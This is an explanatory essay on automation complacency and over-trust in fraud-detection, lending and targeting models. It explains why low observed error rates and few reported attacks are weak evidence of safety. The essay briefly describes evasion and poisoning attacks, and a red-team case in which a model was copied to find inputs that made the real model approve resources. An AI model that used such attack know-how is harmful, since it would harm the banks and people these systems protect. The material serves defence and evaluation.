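# Over-trust in machine-learning decisions in defence and finance: why low observed error rates breed complacency

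## What is over-trust, and who can over-trust a machine-learning system?

Over-trust in a machine-learning system means relying on it more than its actual reliability in a given situation justifies. A machine-learning system is software that gets its behaviour from patterns in data, whereas older software follows rules a programmer wrote. Banks use these systems to detect fraudulent payments and score loan applications, and armed forces use them to find objects in imagery and suggest targets. In many of these uses, a person reviews the system's output before the final decision and is supposed to catch its mistakes. Before machine learning became common, psychologists were already studying whether people could do this job in process plants, ships and aircraft cockpits, and most of the vocabulary for describing over-trust comes from that research.

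Suppose someone uses a customer's bank card at two in the morning to buy £900 of electronics. The bank's model turns the amount, the hour, the shop and the customer's past spending into a score between 0 and 1. This payment scores 0.91, above the bank's threshold of 0.80, so the software holds it and puts an alert in a queue. A fraud analyst opens the alert, sees the score and the account history, and releases the payment, blocks it or rings the customer. Payments that score below 0.80 go straight through, and nobody looks at them unless the bank samples them or a customer complains.

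Now suppose a drone photographs a road near a front line. A model marks one vehicle as a rocket launcher, with a confidence of 0.94, and the software adds the vehicle's coordinates to a list of candidate targets. A targeting officer compares the recommendation with earlier images of the same spot, intelligence reports, and a map layer on which the software marks schools and clinics. The officer rejects the recommendation or passes it to a commander, who decides whether to strike. The 0.94 is a score the model computes, and the officer can treat it as the probability that the vehicle is a launcher only if engineers have checked that the model's scores match real frequencies.

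### Complacency, bias and two kinds of error

Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant, usually after it has worked well. A fraud analyst has become complacent if, after two hundred correct alerts in a row, they no longer open the account history before blocking a payment. Less checking is sometimes warranted, because checking takes time and an analyst may sensibly spend less of it on a £5 payment than on a £900 one.

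Automation bias is giving an automated output more weight than other available evidence. Suppose the targeting officer does open the earlier images and sees that the same vehicle has carried water pipes all week. The officer shows automation bias if they pass the recommendation on anyway because of the 0.94. Complacency differs in that the operator never sees the contrary evidence.

Either tendency can lead to an omission error or a commission error. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. If the stolen card had scored 0.60, no alert would have appeared, and the analyst might therefore have let the payment pass despite a note on file that the customer had lost the card that afternoon. The officer likewise makes an omission error by reading an unmarked stretch of map as clear when it contains a clinic. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when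 the officer passes the vehicle full of pipes along or the analyst blocks an honest customer.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguished the two tendencies by the type of failure. Their participants used automation that worked correctly many times before it first failed. According to Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, wrong advice at that point triggers automation bias, while missing advice reveals complacency. This distinction works in a laboratory because the experimenter chooses the failure, but real incidents are harder to classify. An officer who approved the wrong target may have misjudged the earlier images or never opened them, and a record of the approval alone does not show which. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, reports that researchers had typically studied complacency and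 bias separately, and offers one model to explain both.

### How a model can be wrong

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are right, and it is misleading when the thing to find is rare. Suppose the bank handles a million card payments in a day and 1,000 of them are fraudulent, so the base rate of fraud is one in a thousand. The model flags 800 of the frauds and misses the other 200, which are false negatives. It also flags 4,000 honest payments, which are false positives. Its accuracy is 99.58%, even though five out of six alerts are wrong and a fifth of the frauds get through. Software that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.9%.

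The bank knows only the observed error rate, not these totals. The observed error rate is the share of decisions that someone has found to be wrong. The true error rate is the share that are wrong, including those no one has found.

Errors can also result from an adversarial attack, which is a deliberate attempt to make a model err. In an evasion attack, the attacker manipulates the inputs that the model receives in use, so that it scores a fraudulent payment as ordinary or classifies a launcher as a lorry. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data, so the model is faulty before anyone uses it. The average error rate on everyday cases is a poor guide to performance under either attack, because the attacker chooses which cases to target.

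### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

When five out of six alerts are wrong, analysts may well stop taking alerts seriously. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. Misuse can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. They attributed disuse commonly to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore the base rate when they set the trade-off between false alarms and missed events.

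Lee and See give cases of each in *Trust in automation* (2004). The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefit. Military researchers took up the same pair of terms. In *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues noted that operators often do both. A single fraud analyst could do both in one shift by dismissing alerts as probable false alarms while assuming that every payment without an alert is fine. Telling such an analyst to trust the model less would help with the payments that have no alert, but make the handling of alerts worse.

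Lee and See recommend calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do. They treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. They use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. Defining over-trust by reliance, as the opening definition does, has a practical advantage because a supervisor can check whether the analyst opened the account history but can hardly find out what the analyst felt. Lee and See stress that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because workload and time pressure also affect reliance. For example, an analyst with forty seconds for each alert may accept the score without trusting the model.

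A person's trust can match a system's capability on average and still be wrong in a particular case, so Lee and See add two further properties. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. An officer who relies about equally on a good model and a mediocre one has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function, moment or setting. The officer may have excellent grounds to rely on the model for launchers in open desert at noon, but few for the same vehicles in a dusty town at dusk.

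Specificity is hard to get right with current AI, because skill at one task is weak evidence of skill at a related one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the capabilities of leading general-purpose systems "jagged", because they answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggle with some simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in an image. Fraud models and target detectors are mostly narrower than the systems the report describes, so the finding does not apply to them directly. It is still a reason not to assume that a system that can do the hard part of a job can also do the easy part, even though that assumption works fairly well for human colleagues.

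Lee and See name three bases for trust in automation: performance (what the automation has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). An operator who understood how a fraud model works could notice when a payment fell outside what the model can handle. But operators usually have little understanding of how a machine-learning model works, because even specialists find it hard to explain why a model gave a particular output. Their trust therefore rests mostly on the model's track record. Lee and See also report that trust with a single basis can be volatile, which suggests that the same analyst may go from over-trust to disuse after one embarrassing failure.

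### Engineers and operators

An operator is someone who receives a system's outputs and acts on them, such as a fraud analyst, targeting officer or loan officer. An engineer is someone who builds, tests, secures or maintains the system. Both can over-trust it, but through different decisions.

Operators decide, perhaps hundreds of times in a shift, whether to check an output about a single payment or vehicle, while engineers decide how much to test and defend the whole system. Engineers have to choose where to stop testing because, as Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi point out in *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (2019), there are far too many ways to disturb an AI system's inputs for anyone to try them all. An engineer over-trusts a model by stopping too early, or by leaving the training data poorly guarded because nobody seems to have tampered with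 it. An analyst's lapse affects one customer, whereas an untested weakness is present in every decision the model contributes to.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation affects operators. It deals with industrial process control, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers may see operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. Operators are then left with the tasks that designers could not automate, and with the job of monitoring the automation. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the work better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is working properly. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task" when the computer weighs more factors than a human can, and faster, because nobody can check its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge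 whether they look acceptable.

She also thought that operators will not monitor automation effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. The traditional remedy was to make them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what the numbers are. A fraud analyst could easily tick an on-screen box marked "reviewed" with the same inattention. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems*, published the same year (1983), described such jobs as combining very high responsibility with very little to do.

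Bainbridge argued from earlier studies of attention and from experience in industrial plants. She ran no experiments, and experimenters later studied how far reliability by itself reduces checking. The automatic controllers she discussed followed rules that engineers had specified, so a patient expert could compare a controller's behaviour with its rules afterwards. A machine-learning model has no such list of rules, which leaves its operator somewhat worse off than the operators she described.

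In the same paper, she also wrote that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems, and that people who had collected data on these errors were reluctant to publish it, partly because some types of error may be reported more readily than others. Parasuraman and Riley later used the term "automation abuse" for designers automating functions, and managers putting the result into service, without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator's role then becomes a by-product of the automation, and misuse and disuse both become more likely. An analyst who stops checking may be responding predictably to a job that someone else designed.

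Over-trust is also not limited to one type of person. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected more of the automation's failures than low scorers (53.4% against 18.7%) when its reliability stayed constant. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using. This is a single unexpected result, but it is a reason to doubt that an organisation could solve the problem by hiring sceptics.

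### The explanation to test

A common explanation of over-trust in defence and finance is that machine-learning systems are often right and people seldom report attacks on them, and both facts look like evidence of safety. Engineers who see high accuracy and no attacks spend less on testing and protecting the systems. Operators who see one sound output after another check fewer of them, and when an output does look odd, they are slow to suspect an attack.

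Checking a model less as its errors fall is partly reasonable. If errors drop from one in ten to one in a thousand, an analyst who still checks every output with the same care is wasting effort. Checking less becomes over-trust only when it goes further than the model's actual reliability and the harm a mistake could do justify. A mistaken strike on a water truck does far more harm than a wrongly blocked card payment, so it calls for closer checking. It is even less reasonable to infer that a system is safe because no problems have been seen. Taddeo and colleagues argue that an AI system's past behaviour neither predicts its robustness to future attacks nor shows that an attacker has not already compromised it. They define trust as delegating a task with little or no control over how it is done, and conclude that it is unwarranted for AI in cybersecurity, however well the system has performed.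 This is stricter than Lee and See's position that a high level of trust is appropriate whenever the system's capabilities match it.

Evidence could contradict the complacency explanation. It does not cover failures in which everyone knew the system was inaccurate and used it anyway, or in which the error came from an out-of-date database and no model was involved. Skipped checks and tests may also have other causes. Operators may skip checks because a quota leaves them no time, and engineers may skip tests because a release date is close, whatever the error rate.

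If the explanation is right, though, the process reinforces itself, because people who check less also find fewer errors. A bank that halves the number of unflagged payments it samples will probably record fewer missed frauds the next quarter, even if the model has not changed.

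## What does a low observed error rate show about the errors that matter?

An observed error rate leaves out mistakes that nobody has found and counts each of the others once, however much harm it did. It also describes past cases, while people who rely on a model care about future ones. A model can therefore have a low observed error rate and still be likely to do a lot of harm.

### Rare events

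In the earlier example of a bank with 1,000 frauds in a million payments, software that never flagged anything was 99.9% accurate. Real fraud can be even rarer. In Cyprus in the first half of 2025, e-money had the highest fraud rate by number of any payment type, at only 0.016%, according to Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026). Software that passed every e-money payment would have been 99.984% accurate. Fraud is also rare in the data researchers use for testing. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), a paper on choosing which alerts to inspect, uses a set of 284,807 card transactions with 482 frauds, so a model that finds no fraud would be 99.83% accurate.

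Two models with the same accuracy can also make very different mistakes. Suppose a second model catches 600 of the bank's 1,000 frauds and blocks 600 honest payments. It also misses 400 frauds, making 1,000 mistakes in total, so it too is 99.9% accurate. Engineers can tell the two models apart by recall, the share of frauds caught, which is 60% for the second model and zero for the software that flags nothing. They also use precision, the share of alerts that are right, which is 50% for the second model.

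Low precision is especially dangerous in targeting. Suppose a drone photographs 10,000 vehicles, 10 of which are rocket launchers. A model that finds 9 of the launchers and wrongly marks 1% of the other vehicles is about 99% accurate, yet about 100 of its 109 marks are wrong. The chance that a marked vehicle is a launcher is therefore about 8%, not the 99% an officer might assume from the model's accuracy.

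Error rates also count every mistake equally, however much money it loses. In the euro area, the average fraudulent credit transfer in the second half of 2025 was €1,800, against about €100 for a fraudulent card payment, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026). In Cyprus, cards accounted for 93% of the fraud cases but only 43% of the money, so a model that caught every fraudulent card payment there and nothing else would have missed few cases but over half the money.

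### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose the bank's engineers draw 10,000 of the model's decisions at random, check each one thoroughly and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, but a short calculation gives an upper limit.

Let p be the true error rate. If the checks are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the result of another, each check comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and all n of them come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a completely clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

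(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 10,000 checks without an error put the upper bound on the error rate at about 3/10,000, or 0.03%, with 95% confidence. If the model then makes 1,000,000 decisions, an error rate at that bound would produce about 300 errors. Engineers would need about three million checks without an error to lower the bound to one error in a million.

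The rule is best known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for samples of more than 30. The paper was written for surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no deaths or even no complications. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, and an example of how little a small sample can establish. Up to 31% of patients on the cancer drug cisplatin may suffer permanent hearing loss. If seven patients take cisplatin with a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, doctors can conclude with 90% confidence only that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%.

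Armed forces may have sample sizes closer to the surgeons' than to the bank's. An army that has verified 300 strike recommendations and found no errors can only put an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate, and 1% would be a high rate of mistaken strikes.

The same reasoning applies to systems that learn by trial and error. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) studies such systems when they must keep their average cost below a safety limit. It proves that a system whose average cost exceeds the limit can still produce a sample in which every observation is identical. A valid test therefore needs a margin for error even when the data show no variation.

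The upper bound is a cautious limit, and the most likely number of errors is lower than 300. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn that this caution can backfire when people use the bound in later decisions. They prefer to combine the sample with existing knowledge, such as the error rate of the model's previous version. They also warn against starting from supposed ignorance, because different ways of representing ignorance can give conflicting advice. In the bank's case, two common ones give estimates of about 100 and about 50 errors in the million. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several of these bounds. If a payment passes through five models, each with a bound of 300 errors, the total of 1,500 is much more pessimistic than a 95% bound on the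 total would be.

After 10,000 checks, the engineers may have seen some kinds of error, such as a misread currency, but not others. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) examines how common an unseen kind could be. If there are M possible kinds, a simple 95% upper bound that holds for all the unseen ones at once is ln(M/0.05)/n, where n is the number of checks. With 100 kinds and 10,000 checks, the bound is 0.076%, so an unseen kind of error could still occur 760 times in a million decisions. The paper also proves that when the number of possible kinds is unlimited, no useful bound can depend on the sample size alone; it must use the pattern of what has already been seen. Fraud arguably has no fixed list of kinds, because fraudsters keep inventing new methods.

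All these bounds assume that the checkers recognise every error they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking any claim of zero events by asking how thorough the detection was, how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. If the bank's checkers notice only half the errors in front of them, the upper bound doubles to 0.06%, or 600 errors in a million decisions.

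### Errors that come together

The rule of three assumes independent checks, but a model's errors often have a common cause. Loan officers differ in their habits, so one officer's blind spot affects only that officer's customers. A single model applies the same learned patterns to every case, so if it gets an input wrong once, it will usually get it wrong again. If dust on a lens makes a model mistake a water truck for a launcher, the model will probably make the same mistake with every water truck that afternoon.

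Suppose engineers checked 10,000 images from 100 drone flights, 100 from each flight, and found no errors. If the conditions on a flight cause the system to misjudge either all of its images or none of them, the engineers have in effect made only 100 independent checks. The upper bound on the error rate is then 3%, or 30,000 errors in a million decisions, compared with 300 if all 10,000 checks were independent.

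Most real cases are less extreme. A standard approximation from survey statistics divides the number of checks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per flight and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same flight. With a correlation of 0.1, which would be easy to overlook, the 10,000 checks are worth about 917 independent ones, and the bound is about 3,300 errors in a million.

Errors that occur close together can also do more harm than the same number spread out over time. A bank can absorb 300 wrongly approved payments over a year as a routine cost. If all 300 occur within ten minutes, the money may be gone before anyone looks at the first complaint.

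People make a similar assumption of independence when they rely on human review. Suppose a model misses 1% of frauds, and an analyst working without it would miss 10%. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.1% of frauds would get past both. But automation bias may lead an analyst who sees a low score first to look less carefully at the frauds the model missed. If the analyst always accepts the score, the full 1% gets through, as it would without the review.

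### Outcomes nobody learns

Sometimes even careful checking can't show whether a decision was right. When a bank refuses a loan, it does not find out whether the customer would have repaid it. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this *The Selective Labels Problem*. A label is the recorded outcome of a case, such as "repaid" or "defaulted", and labels are selective when earlier decisions determine which cases get one. Their example was bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases them.

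D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. When loan officers had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. But there was no repayment record for loans that the officers had refused and the model would have approved. Without further assumptions, an evaluator can only work out the best and worst cases for those loans.

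The range of possible default rates can be wide. Suppose a model would approve 6,000 loan applications. Loan officers approved 5,000 of these, and 250 of the borrowers defaulted; the officers refused the other 1,000. If all the refused applicants would have repaid, the model's default rate is 250 in 6,000, or 4.2%. If all of them would have defaulted, it is 1,250 in 6,000, or 20.8%. An evaluator who looked only at the 5,000 approved loans would report 5%.

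D'Amour also points out that the visible and invisible mistakes affect different people. The lender loses money on a default and sees the loss, while a wrongful refusal mainly hurts the applicant and doesn't appear in the repayment data. The lender therefore has less reason to look for wrongful refusals, which are also harder to find.

A model can even produce a perfect record this way. In a simple example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the model accepts only one type of applicant, all of whom turn out well. The lender therefore sees only good outcomes, whatever would have happened to the people it turned away. Engineers who retrained the model on those outcomes would have no failures to learn from.

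A lender can measure the problem by approving some loans at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from the lender Monedo that included 1,967 such loans. Of these, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans accepted in the usual way. Part of this difference reflects the lender's success in screening out bad risks. But anyone who tests a new model on accepted loans is therefore testing it on an unusually easy group.

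In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a model tested on previously accepted applicants appeared to have a bad-loan rate of 1.4%. On a representative set of new applicants, about 21% of the loans it would accept were bad. The error was much smaller on the lender's real data, where testing only on accepted applicants typically misjudged the bad-loan rate by about 3.6 percentage points. In the simulation, the bias was worst when the lender accepted few applicants, so it is less of a concern for a bank that approves nearly everyone.

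Fraud teams learn more of their outcomes than lenders do, but late and incompletely. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains that investigators have time to check only some of the alerts, and that some of the customers who could report a missed fraud rarely read their statements. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay on a real system. Only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, while most were blocked within a week to ten days. A bank that counts its missed frauds every evening will therefore get a reassuringly low number, because most of that day's frauds have not yet been discovered.

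A strike can destroy the evidence of whether it was justified. Suppose the targeting officer accepts the model's recommendation to strike the vehicle that had been carrying water pipes. Later images show a burnt wreck that could have been a launcher or a lorry. If the unit records a success because the missile hit the vehicle, the model's observed error rate stays at zero. When an officer rejects a recommendation and the vehicle drives away, the unit may never find out whether that decision was right either.

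### Inputs an adversary chooses

Even with complete records, the rule of three applies to future cases only if they come from the same mix as the sample, and an attacker changes the mix. Suppose 3 in every 10,000 payments by honest customers have a combination of amount, shop and hour that leads the model to make an error. A fraudster who finds such a combination by trial and error can use it repeatedly, and the model's error rate on that fraudster's payments will then be close to 100%. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that attackers often work through legitimate channels and need not trigger any immediate anomaly.

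Fraud methods can also change while the overall fraud rate stays the same. The European Banking Authority (2025), in a joint report with the European Central Bank, found that payment fraud in the European Economic Area remained at about 0.002% of the value of transactions, although total fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. Strong customer authentication, which requires extra proof of identity, still worked against the types of fraud it was designed for, but fraudsters were increasingly manipulating customers into making the payments themselves. The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report*, which covers a study by the European Payments Council, describes criminals combining several techniques and payment methods in one attack. A model that performed well on last year's frauds has not been tested on these combinations.

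A formula shows how hostile inputs can disappear into an average:

observed error rate = (1 − q) × e_n × c_n + q × e_a × c_a

Here q is the share of inputs that are hostile, e_n and e_a are the error rates on normal and hostile inputs, and c_n and c_a are the chances that someone finds an error on each kind of input. The first term of the formula gives the errors found on normal inputs, and the second gives those found on hostile inputs.

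The following figures are invented. A bank processes 1,000,000 transactions. Its model gets 0.5% of normal transactions and 80% of hostile ones wrong. Someone finds 90% of the errors on normal transactions, but only 10% of those on hostile ones. An error on a normal transaction costs $20, perhaps for a phone call to an annoyed customer, and an error on a hostile one costs $5,000. The table compares two levels of attack, with counts and losses rounded.

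| Invented example, per 1,000,000 transactions | q = 0.01% | q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile transactions | 100 | 1,000 |
| Normal errors found | 4,500 | 4,496 |
| Hostile errors found | 8 | 80 |
| Observed error rate | 0.451% | 0.458% |
| Undiscovered hostile errors | 72 | 720 |
| Loss from normal errors | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Loss from hostile errors | $400,000 | $4,000,000 |

Attacks increase tenfold and total losses rise from about $0.5 million to $4.1 million, but the observed error rate barely changes. The bank finds 68 more errors than before, in a total of about 4,500. The count would vary by about that much by chance (its standard deviation is 67), so a manager watching the rate would have no reason to suspect anything.

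The observed rate can even fall as the danger grows. If engineers improve the model on normal transactions and e_n drops from 0.5% to 0.4% while attacks increase tenfold, the observed rate falls to 0.368%. The bank's losses are still about $4.1 million, eight times what they were before.

The example depends heavily on the low value of c_a. If someone found 90% of hostile errors, the observed rate would rise from 0.457% to 0.522%, which a careful manager might notice, and only 80 hostile errors would stay hidden. A low value is more realistic for some crimes than for others. The owner of a stolen card will probably complain eventually, but money laundering often leaves no customer with a reason to complain, so a model that misses it may never be corrected.

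Counting hostile errors separately would also help, since the number found rises from 8 to 80. But someone would have to recognise a found error as hostile, and an attacker may have disguised it as an ordinary mistake. The bank cannot determine q from its records either, even if they show no reported attacks, because unnoticed attacks go unreported.

### When a low observed error rate is good evidence

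A low observed error rate is good evidence when people verify the outcomes, conditions stay stable, nobody is trying to fool the model, and there are enough independent checks for the harm at stake. Suppose an army uses a model to predict how much fuel its supply convoys will burn. Gauges show the actual amount after every trip, the lorries and roads change slowly, and an enemy would gain little by spoiling the forecast. If the model has been close enough on 3,000 varied trips in a row, the upper bound on its error rate is about 0.1%. A planner who still worked out every forecast by hand would be relying on the model too little.

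Card fraud detection partly meets these conditions, because many victims complain within days, but fraudsters adapt. Target recognition near a front line may meet none of them, since strikes often go unverified, the terrain and equipment change, and the enemy has good reason to use camouflage and decoys. The same observed error rate of 0.5% would therefore justify much more reliance on the fuel model than on the target model.

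Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, states such conditions precisely for fraud teams deciding which payments a model may approve or block by itself. Deng first proves that past data alone is not enough to make this decision. Unless the bank assumes something about how fast fraud can change, its past data cannot rule out that a group of today's payments, whose outcomes are not yet known, could all be honest or all be fraudulent.

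Deng's procedure therefore has the bank audit payments at random, wait for the outcomes, and choose which period to use without looking at the errors in it. The bank also declares in advance how quickly it thinks the risk could grow. It adds an allowance for the age of its evidence to the statistical bound, and automates only if the sum is below its risk limit. For a single test with no errors, the statistical bound is the exact one that Carter and Woolson give. Suppose 10,000 audits that found no errors are 30 days old on average, and the bank allows for the error rate to rise by 0.001 percentage points a day. The allowance raises the bound from 0.03% to 0.06%, or up to 600 errors in a million payments.

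Deng tested the procedure with simulated audits on three public sets of financial transactions. If the risk did not change over time, the procedure could safely hand 67% to 84% of transactions to the model. This suggests that a low error rate can justify a lot of automation, although constant risk is the assumption a fraudster is most likely to break. If the error rate in the example rose by 0.01 percentage points a day, the same clean audits would be consistent with about 3,300 errors in a million.

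## What do few reported attacks show?

The number of attacks that organisations report depends on how many happen, how many they notice, and how many of those they make public. A low number could therefore mean that attackers rarely target machine-learning models, or that attacks go unnoticed or unreported. Evidence about attacks on models in everyday use comes mainly from a few surveys and public collections of incidents.

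### What practitioners have seen

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system or workflow. But Grosse and colleagues found that only five of the 24 (3.6% of the sample) had described attacks on machine learning. Nine gave too little detail to classify, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary security problems, such as criminals hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency.

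Even some of those five are doubtful. Three described evasion. In one, job seekers had spammed a recruitment system. The other two involved image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. The remaining two described poisoning. One was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees, who labelled the training data and felt threatened by automation, had stalled or sabotaged the work.

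Grosse and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and online communities, so the sample may not represent the industry. Only 5% of respondents worked in finance or insurance. Just 29% said they knew about attacks on machine learning, and the others might not have recognised one. Up to 35 respondents were academics without industry experience, which could have lowered the number of attacks reported. The survey is four years old, so it is better evidence about the early 2020s than about today.

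A more recent figure is ten times as high. In Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026), *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, five of 14 survey respondents (35.7%) reported direct encounters with adversarial threats. Eight of the 14 worked in finance and the rest in IT, energy, education and professional services, but the paper does not say which sectors the five worked in.

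The survey counted an encounter when a respondent answered yes to the question "Have you already encountered adversarial AI threats (e.g., evasion, data poisoning)?" The question did not specify a period, or require that the attack had succeeded or had targeted the respondent's own employer. The paper does not describe the five encounters, so readers cannot sort them as Grosse and colleagues sorted their 24. Its abstract gives a different figure, 28.6%, but in the results that is the share of respondents who had encountered misuse of customer-facing systems such as chatbots.

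Five out of 14 would be weak evidence even from a random sample, because it is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 13% to 65%. The participants were volunteers, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to take part. Karaosman and colleagues therefore do not claim to estimate how common attacks are. Their study was about AI that helps security teams gather and analyse information about attackers, so their figure is weak evidence about fraud or credit models.

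### Public collections of incidents

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. Trend Micro, a security company that contributed a case study, reported that MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 33 for September 2025, Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 42 for November, and EC-Council, a training organisation, has since counted 57.

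Not all of these were hostile attacks. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes a 2020 attack by Microsoft's own red team, a group assigned to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it. The team queried an internal model often enough to build a copy of it, found inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the real model approve computing resources it should have refused. MITRE now grades each technique by the evidence for it. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

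The recent growth of ATLAS does not show that attacks on fraud-detection or targeting models are increasing. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* attribute the expansion to collaboration with industry, and many of the new techniques concern AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

The AI Incident Database is much larger. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents. The current inclusion rules, in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), require a publicly documented, specific event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. The harm must also be one that probably would not have happened in the same way without the system. Editors don't rule on whether each allegation is true.

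These rules leave out many attacks. A weakness that nobody has exploited does not count as an incident, and a near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually does not. By the same logic, the database would usually leave out an attack that a bank's built-in controls blocked.

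The rules also let in many events that are not attacks on models. For example, the database includes cases in which criminals used AI as a tool to clone a voice and trick someone into sending money. In a roundup of recent incidents, the AI Incident Database (2026) notes that deepfake scams remain prominent, and describes its record as "a fraction of the unreported (or underreported) reality". Neither collection can give a rate of attack, because nobody knows how many models are deployed.

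### Why attacks go unreported

An attack on a model can look like an ordinary error. One of Grosse and colleagues' respondents described something "kind of like a poisoning attack", in which one family of malware was so common in the training data that a new model performed worse than the last one. The cause was a badly configured filter. An attacker who had flooded the data with that malware might have produced the same symptoms, and a hurried team might still have blamed the filter.

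Engineers need records to tell the two apart. Suppose a fraudster makes fifty small payments to learn what a bank's model will approve, then makes a large one. If the bank stores only its final decision on each payment, engineers cannot later work out which version of the model was running or what scores it gave. One of Karaosman and colleagues' interviewees complained that nobody tells staff when a tool was last retrained or how its performance is measured. The bank's fraud team may also refund the customer and record the loss as card fraud without mentioning the model.

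Even an organisation that recognises an attack may not report it. A bank that announces one could frighten its customers and show other criminals what works, so it has little reason to do so unless the law or a reporting scheme makes disclosure compulsory or safe. Some participants in research by Karaosman and colleagues withheld information even though the researchers had signed non-disclosure agreements. Armed forces usually classify such cases because a public report could show an enemy which of its methods had worked.

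### How much silence should change an estimate

Suppose a bank's engineers think there is a 20% chance that someone attacked their model last year. If someone did, there was a 10% chance that staff would have noticed. Staff noticed no attack.

Out of 1,000 banks in this position, attackers would target 200, of which 20 would notice and 180 would not. The other 800 would have no attack to notice. Of the 980 banks that noticed nothing, 180 (18.4%) would therefore have been attacked. A year without a detected attack should lower the engineers' estimate only from 20% to about 18%.

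If the chance of noticing is 90%, only 20 of the 200 targeted banks stay silent. They are then 20 out of 820 silent banks, so the estimate falls to about 2%. In general, if a is the chance of an attack before anyone looks at the records and d is the chance of noticing one, the chance of an attack given silence is

a(1 − d) / (a(1 − d) + 1 − a)

The table applies this formula to three starting estimates.

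| Chance of attack before looking | After silence, if d = 10% | After silence, if d = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 18% | 2% |
| 90% | 89% | 47% |

When an attack would probably go unnoticed, a lack of reports should barely change an engineer's initial estimate of how likely one is. Engineers who call an attack unlikely then need another reason, such as nobody having anything to gain from it.

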